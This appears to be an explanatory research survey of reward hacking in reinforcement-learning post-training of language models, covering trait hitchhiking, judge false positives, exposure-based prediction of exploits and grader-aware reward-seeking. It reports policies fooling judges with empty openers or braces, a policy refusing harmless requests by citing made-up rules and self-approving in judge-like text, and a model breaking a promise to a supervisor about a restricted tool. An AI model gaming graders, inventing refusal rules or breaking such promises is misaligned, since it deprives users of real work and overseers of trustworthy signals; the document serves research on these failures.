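Many current graders can't produce extreme scores. An LLM judge that marks from 0 to 9 has a bounded error, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also limits an outlier's influence, since an answer that beats seven tied ones gets the same advantage whether it leads by one point or a million. But neither safeguard protects against the half-point bonus for long answers.

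### How a trait spreads from one update to the next

The exponential formula gives the end point of training but not the path. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for the path by treating the policy's possible answers as a population. Let $s$ be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, and let $T$ be the average of $s$, so that $T$ is the share of answers with the trait. Let $\omega$ be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the share is then

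$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. The full equation has a second term for cases where the same answer gets a different trait score after the update. That term matters for traits measured inside the network, since an update can change how the network represents them. It is zero for traits visible in the text, such as length or flattery.

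Suppose the earlier policy, which gives long answers 10% of the time, gets an update that makes each long answer 9% more probable and each short one 1% less probable. The covariance is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (1.09 - 0.99) = 0.009$, so the share of long answers rises from 10% to 10.9%. If every later update changes the odds by the same factor, the share reaches 94% after about 52 updates. The share grows fastest when long and short answers are about equally common, so a developer who checks only the first few updates may see very little change.

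Under the equation, a trait can spread even if the grader doesn't reward it, because it tends to occur in answers that score well for another reason. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They first demonstrated it with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on quality, and they controlled how a second trait correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

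They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. In the main runs, each prompt suggested an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training, from 10% to 90% of the time. Afterwards they measured how much more often the model picked a given wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer than when it suggested a different wrong one.

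Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The models had to answer with a single letter and had no room to show their working, so copying the suggestion probably earned more reward than relying on their own arithmetic. The reward was unbiased, because it gave no credit for agreement as such. A developer who sees flattery or deference increase during training therefore can't conclude that the grader favours it.

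The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in all these runs. This is expected, because the equation is an algebraic identity and has to hold if $\omega$ and $s$ are measured accurately. The experiments mainly show that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate the change. The equation also requires the answer's probability under the updated policy, so it accounts for a change that has already happened and doesn't identify which part of the training process caused it.

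*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) addresses that question of cause. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report verifying the framework empirically across reinforcement-learning pipelines. They argue that the debate over how traits change in training has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give the two sides something in common to test.

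Such a framework would help developers choose the right fix. If flattery spreads because the judge gives it extra points, correcting the judge should help. But if it spreads because agreeing with the user is often the easiest way to be correct, as in the arithmetic experiment, even an unbiased judge would reinforce it, and the developer would have to change the prompts.

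## Which flaws in a judge a policy finds first

A judge can have many flaws, and a policy may exploit only one or two of them. It is easiest to study which ones with judges that check responses against a reference answer, because researchers can use the known answer to identify the judge's mistakes.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only an opening phrase, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, kept marking as correct. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

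The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten empty answers, including opening phrases, punctuation marks and a single blank space. The questions came from three mathematics datasets and two general reasoning datasets. The table also gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, which uses human-checked labels to test judges that compare answers with a reference.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one dataset | VerifyBench accuracy |
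|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

The two most vulnerable judges did well on VerifyBench, presumably because ordinary answers are rarely blank. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy would not have known about the vulnerability.

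Choosing a larger judge didn't reliably help either. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and good accuracy, but the false-positive rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts cut the 72-billion model's average false-positive rate on one general dataset from 51% to 5%, but raised the 7-billion model's rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%.

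Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the two answers, worked better. On GSM8K, the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate fell from 88% to zero. A judge that is given the question may solve the problem and compare its own solution with the reference, instead of checking the policy's answer. But on one of the general datasets, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. Judges also often need the question to assess an open-ended answer.

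Zhao and colleagues also trained a more robust judge. From a set of 160,000 judging examples, they drew 20,000 at random and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the questions. They kept only the first sentence of each new answer, which usually just announced what the solution would do, and labelled it as an incorrect answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on all 180,000 examples had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and agreed with human verdicts about as well as GPT-4o did.

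Most of that improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. Training the model as a judge on those alone cut its average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The new examples mainly reduced the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%. The ten test answers weren't among the new examples but were similar in kind, so the low rates may not extend to other flaws.

Some newer judges have far fewer flaws of this kind. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges with 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer to 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and the word "True" on 0.4%, and rejected everything else. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the same year, accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of the problems.

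### Exposure

A policy can exploit a judge's flaw only if it sometimes writes answers that trigger the flaw, and the judge's false-positive rate doesn't measure how often that happens. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which the policy never exploited a judge that failed many false-positive tests, but did exploit a more accurate judge fine-tuned from the first one.

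To explain such cases, Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the starting policy produces it, $\hat{p}$, times the judge's false-positive rate on it. Multiplying by the number of answers per training step, $N$, gives the expected number of rewarded answers per step:

$$N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step and sometimes produces three patterns that the judge accepts.

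| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | False-positive rate | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 60% | 6.1 |
| B | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |
| C | 5% | 10% | 1.3 |

B fools the judge most easily, and the policy writes C most often, but A earns the most rewards. If exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewards, the policy should exploit A first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this prediction with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers contained any of the 14 patterns, too few for training to pick up during their runs. So they first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They made three starting policies this way and rotated the shares, so that every pattern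 was rare in one and common in another. The judges' false-positive rates stayed the same throughout, so the effect of how often the policy used a pattern could be separated from the effect of how often the judges wrongly accepted it.

Before each run, they recorded every pattern's exposure. The main experiment had 36 runs:

- 24 runs combined four judges, two levels of problem difficulty and the three starting policies.
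- Nine runs used three further judges on hard problems only.
- Three control runs used policies fine-tuned without any of the patterns.

Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, and each step sampled eight answers to each of 32 prompts. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. At each evaluation, the researchers measured the share of test answers that showed a given pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

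Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure.

| Predictor | Runs in which it picked the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The last column covers the first 24 runs and measures how well each quantity predicts whether the policy exploits a pattern at all. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher value than a randomly chosen unexploited one. The false-positive rate alone does nearly as well as exposure on this measure, so it's still useful for deciding which flaws to worry about, but it is much worse at predicting which of them the policy will exploit first.

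When exposure was twice as high, the policy also began exploiting a pattern in roughly half as many steps. By then it had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for that pattern. In the 36 runs, no pattern that started below about 1.9 rewarded answers per step took hold.

The experiment also reproduced Huang and colleagues' puzzling result. The more accurate of the two judges was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the other, but it accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, while the other did so on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

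#### Fewer patterns, and patched judges

In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect in real data. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two patterns, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs that exposure and one of the simpler predictors ranked in opposite order. In four runs, the pattern with the higher exposure had the lower false-positive rate, but the policy produced it about four to six times as often as the other. In the other two runs, the policy produced the higher-exposure pattern less often, but the judge accepted it three times as often. The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six runs.

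In four more runs, the researchers simulated a patched judge by having a program reject one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run because it had never relied on the blocked one. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy found another, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Patching the flaws one by one could therefore take a developer many rounds.

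In three of the six two-pattern runs, the policy had switched from its first exploit to the other pattern by step 300. Once most answers in a group use the same exploit, GRPO compares exploits with one another and reinforces whichever the judge accepts more often. Exposure therefore suggests which pattern the policy will exploit first, and the false-positive rate gives some idea of which it may exploit next.

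### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight tries, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. In 7 of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and in no pair did it exploit the judge only on easy ones.

GRPO's normalization helps to explain this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, with rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is $q$. An accepted answer is $1-q$ above it. The sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$, so the advantage of an accepted answer is

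$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

(The earlier example of one accepted answer in eight gave 2.65 instead of 2.47 because it used the population standard deviation, which divides by 8 instead of 7.)

| Accepted answers out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 5 | +0.72 | −1.21 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

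On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only answer in its group that the judge accepts, so it gets an advantage of about 2.5. On an easy problem, the judge may also accept four correct answers, so the exploit gets only about 0.7. In the first ten training steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. Accepted exploits therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

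The last column of the table matters too, because the judge rejects some exploits. If it accepts an exploit with probability FPR and the policy's answers in general with probability $q_0$, the exploit's average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Training makes an exploit more common only if the exploit gets a higher average reward than trying to solve the problem. For an exploit that works half the time, the average advantage is +0.75 when the judge accepts 20% of the policy's answers, so training makes the exploit more common. When the judge accepts 65%, the average advantage is −0.31, and training suppresses the exploit.

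This also explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a patched judge. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage. Multiplying the policy's rate by this average advantage, instead of by the false-positive rate alone, raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993.

The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of datasets, so they differed in more than difficulty. The gap in advantages remained when the researchers looked only at problems from one source, but they didn't train policies on a single source.

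### How far the prediction carries over

All this evidence comes from one small policy, on one kind of problem, over fairly short runs. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. The researchers looked only for patterns they already knew about, and a more capable policy might find others.

The biggest limitation is that they had to add the patterns themselves. The three control runs without the patterns showed no exploitation. But the run by Zhao and colleagues collapsed without anyone deliberately adding empty answers to the training data, so a policy that almost never writes them may not be safe. Their policy may have started with a higher rate of empty answers, or longer training may have given a rare answer more chances to earn a reward.

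Checking for known patterns takes relatively few samples. Lyu and colleagues estimated the policy's rates from 4,000 samples, about 5% of the answers generated in one of their training runs.

### Biases that accompany good answers

A policy that fools a judge with a lone brace outputs it in place of a solution. In open-ended writing, however, most biases concern something a policy can add to a real answer, such as a compliment. How soon a policy exploits such a bias may depend on whether the added feature tends to appear in good answers or bad ones.

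Wang and colleagues studied this in CHERRL, their environment with a deliberately biased reward. A second judge adds 0.5 to the ordinary judge's score if an answer has a chosen trait. This bonus is large, since they count a task as completed when the ordinary score is above 0.5. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with four traits: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. They tried each trait on an instruction-following dataset (VerInstruct) and a medical one (HealthBench).

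Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. To find when it began, the researchers looked for the first step at which the total score had diverged from the ordinary judge's score and the trait had become common among high-scoring answers. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

They also used an odds ratio to measure how strongly each trait was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. If 30% of successful answers and 20% of unsuccessful ones have a trait, the odds ratio is (0.3/0.7)/(0.2/0.8), or about 1.7. A value below 1 means the trait is more common in unsuccessful answers.

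| Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the policy began exploiting traits with higher odds ratios earlier, which fits the idea of trait hitchhiking. However, none of the traits was much more common in successful answers. The clearest contrast is that the policy usually exploited traits early if they had little to do with success, but took more than 450 steps to exploit traits that went with failure. Six runs are too few to rule out that other differences between the traits explain the pattern.

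The two settings without hacking were blessings on VerInstruct and the special format on HealthBench. The judge would have rewarded these traits almost every time they appeared, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced them on those tasks and might have needed longer to find them.

After onset, the trait usually spread quickly, except for the format on VerInstruct. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each trait, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time, so its limited ability to produce the format probably slowed the exploitation.

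Hacking also made the policies less skilled. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers, some of the hacked policies scored about as well as the original model or better, so a developer who checked only that benchmark could have missed the damage.

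### Whether policies learn to aim at the grader

A policy can produce all of these results by repeating what earned a reward, without representing that a grader exists. But a policy might also learn to infer what its grader rewards and act on that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. Reward-seeking would make exploits harder to predict from exposure, because the policy could deliberately try something that it almost never wrote before training.

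Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that habitually skips difficult tests because this used to earn rewards is hacking, even if it has no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

In the study, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, next to stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. The researchers selected this transcript as an illustration, and such tests aren't reliable measurements, because a model's answer may depend on signs that the prompt is a trap.

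They therefore changed what the model believed about its grader through further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about an imaginary world. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. The grader gap is then

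$$\text{rate}(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want the opposite}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader wants the opposite},\ \text{users want } f)$$

where each rate is how often a copy's code has the feature $f$. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The documents need to describe a conflict between what the grader rewards and what someone else wants. If a model learned only that the grader rewards list comprehensions, it might conclude that users want them too. A helpful model would then change its code in the same way as a reward-seeking one.

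To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please.

They then measured several checkpoints from an o3 training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

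Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't complete the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise in close to 87% of cases before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped breaking them when it learned from documents that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring task completion.

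Training a model to hack rewards had a similar effect. An unmodified gpt-oss-120b had a grader gap of 33 points on list comprehensions, and a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack had a gap of 86. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary, reports that a version of Kimi K2.5 with the same kind of training changed much less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned hacking less strongly.

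These experiments show that some models' behaviour depends on what they believe about a grader, but they don't directly test training with an LLM judge. The imaginary grader scored code in training with verifiable rewards, and the o3 checkpoints lacked the safety training a released model would get. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may seek reward on coding tasks and behave differently in ordinary conversation.

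Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result by applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It found no increase in reward-seeking, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward. This was one person's project for a training course, though its author released the code, documents and outputs. The o3 result could still be right, because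 o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, including capability and training.

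## Whether stronger judges give better training signals

Developers usually choose a grader by checking how often it agrees with reference labels on a fixed set of answers. In the previous section, policies more often exploited the judge that did better on such a test. To find out whether these tests predict in general how well a grader works in training, researchers have to train a separate policy against each of many graders, which few have the resources to do. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such runs as the strongest test of a new judge, but instead uses a test that needs less compute, in which the judge picks a winner from eight answers in a knockout tournament.

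### What benchmark scores predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five areas, the grader scores four answers to each prompt. Only one answer is good, so guessing picks it 25% of the time. The sixth area has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The grader should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

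Researchers compared the benchmark scores with results in two practical uses. In the first, each of 113 reward models picked the best of 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The benchmark scores predicted these results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

In the second, they used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model against 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so benchmark scores were useful only for ruling out the weakest reward models. The researchers reported the best checkpoint for each reward model, which may hide differences that appear later in training, once policies start to exploit some reward models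 more than others.

Some of the top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They were trained from a different post-trained version of Llama than the policy was. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a strong reward model's training recipe instead of using the finished model.

Other studies found an even weaker connection. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the best reward models of that time showed a negative correlation between their scores on the first RewardBench and the quality of the policies they trained. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies against 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward stayed below 0.4. They measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, so irrelevant test questions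 can't explain the weak result. (Another reward model stood in for true reward.)

The results of picking the best of 16 answers are easier to predict than the results of training, because picking doesn't change the policy. Training moves the policy toward answers that the benchmark may not contain. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a policy that only chooses a point on a plane. The reward model ranked the starting policy's choices accurately, but its accuracy dropped as training changed the policy, and true reward rose and then fell. For the same reason, a judge's performance in a knockout among eight answers is only weak evidence of how it would perform in training.

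### Why a reward has to vary

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the reward variance, which measures how much a grader's scores differ among the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

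where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. Suppose a policy gives four answers equally often, with true qualities of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Answer | True quality | Accurate grader | Less accurate grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 0.48 | 0.1 |

The second grader ranks B and C in the wrong order, but its scores are much more spread out than the first grader's. Plain policy-gradient training changes each answer's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the average. So if training can adjust each answer separately, average quality initially rises about 16 times as fast with the second grader as with the first.

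Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. This bound holds even for a grader that ranks every pair correctly.

They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. An existing reward model served as the ground truth and labelled the training data for five new reward models, which differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. A sixth reward model kept the ground truth's rankings but placed its scores closer together. The table shows the ground truth, the sixth model, and the two of the five with the most and fewest training pairs from the policy.

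| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward, which was perfectly accurate but had low variance by design, improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the experiment's design, because the squeezed reward was one of only six graders.

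Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Variance isn't enough by itself either. One of four public reward models had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward. The best of the four depended on the policy.

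GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly solves this problem. With it, the model in the four-answer example would learn slightly faster from the accurate grader than from the other. But the division doesn't help when a nearly constant judge score is only one part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a reward that combines a judge's score with the chance that a program succeeds. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, only the program's result affects the ranking.

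Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off for LLM judges in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Their judges assessed medical and scientific answers against each criterion of a rubric, giving either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than true-or-false verdicts did, but training on ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The researchers point to the ratings' finer scale, which left fewer answers tied. Most of the gains were small, and with a weaker 3-billion-parameter judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons.

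### Which errors slow a policy down

Shang and colleagues add that the effect of a grader's error depends on which answers the policy tends to give. In their simplest model, training raises or lowers an answer's logit (the raw score that the policy converts into a probability) at the rate

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

An error in an answer's score matters little if the policy almost never gives that answer, because $\pi_\theta(y)$ is then close to zero. This matches the evidence on exposure in the previous section. An error also tends to be harmless if the answer still scores below the policy's average, because training will suppress that answer anyway.

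A grading error can even help training. Suppose the policy gives the best answer a probability of 1% and a mediocre answer 20%, and the correct rewards are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one, and −1 for all others. With these rewards, the logit of the mediocre answer initially rises more than 17 times as fast as that of the best one, and the policy can then settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy learns the best answer directly.

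They saw this in practice when they trained a small model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. If one was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each constraint could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both could teach it to satisfy both.

The researchers used this theory to improve the accuracy measure so that it doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

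### Judges trained on the same labels

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of judges. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on scores from gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, which also graded the trained policies. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

Krippendorff's alpha measures each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers. On the scale used here, 100 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The last column shows how gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies changed over training.

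| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet only the smaller judge's policies kept gaining.

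Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. By then, their scores from gpt-oss-120b had dropped sharply for every judge size and every starting policy. Larger judges generally delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but didn't prevent it. *HARVE* (2026) also reports that size alone doesn't make a grader robust. It tests eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit a grader. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion on most kinds of exploit.

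Liu and colleagues tried two ways to stop policies from hacking the 14-billion-parameter judge. Giving the judge rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt made it more accurate, but policies trained against it still hacked it. Adding a KL penalty didn't stop the hacking at any of the four strengths they tested, though they tested it only with the Llama policy.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, peaked higher than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then declined too.

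### A high score for refusing to answer

The sudden rise came about because the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing the tasks. It refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay about habits, and cited a made-up rule against exactly what the user had asked for. It then assessed its own refusal as correct, in text that seemed to come from outside the answer. The researchers inspected about 100 answers and found this pattern throughout.

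In one published example, gpt-oss-120b treated the made-up rule as real, reasoned that the policy model was right to refuse, and gave the answer a 9. Its instructions already included a rule against manipulation, and it still failed to detect the trick after the researchers added rules specifically against it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% on the 250 creative writing prompts, after the benchmark's correction for style, such as length and formatting. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 89.2%. On the benchmark's harder prompts, which include software and mathematics problems, the policy scored only 39.1%.

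Another Llama policy, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own, which put the other answer at a disadvantage. All of these judges date from 2025, so newer ones may be harder to exploit.

The detailed examples all come from policies that started as Llama. Policies that started as either of the two Qwen models also scored high with gpt-oss-120b but did less well on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. Llama may have written unnecessary refusals or comments on its own answers more often before training, and so encountered the trick more often. Testing this would require counting such answers in all three starting models.

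### Why some reasoning judges gave different results

The reasoning judges in the table first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without that step, using only reinforcement learning on the scores, the policies hacked them much as they had hacked the non-reasoning judges. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way had an agreement of 86.0, almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the reasoning, but the gold judge's scores for the policies trained against these two judges moved in opposite directions.

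Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs detailed supervision of its reasoning as well as its final scores. But a judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also learn its blind spots, and a policy that fools the judge would then fool gpt-oss-120b too. Scores from gpt-oss-120b would rise under either explanation, so it would help to have the same policies graded by people or by a judge that the trick doesn't fool.

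The amount of reasoning also made a difference. The researchers trained three 8-billion-parameter judges on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at low, medium and high effort:

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Policies trained against the low-effort judge hacked it more severely. Those trained against the medium-effort judge did better, especially the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average they scored below those trained against the high-effort judge. Since gpt-oss-120b graded all of them, a higher score could mean that a policy gave better answers or that it exploited the grader more effectively.

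Writing a critique before the verdict doesn't help every judge. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, judges that gave the verdict before the critique trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. The advantage was clearest with the 3-billion-parameter judge, perhaps because a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

### When the gold judge can be fooled

Liu and colleagues' finding that policies hack non-reasoning judges is fairly secure, because the gold judge's scores fell while the training scores rose. The apparent success of reasoning judges is less secure, because the rise in the gold judge's scores could reflect a bias that both judges share. The design can't detect such a bias, a limitation it shares with the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

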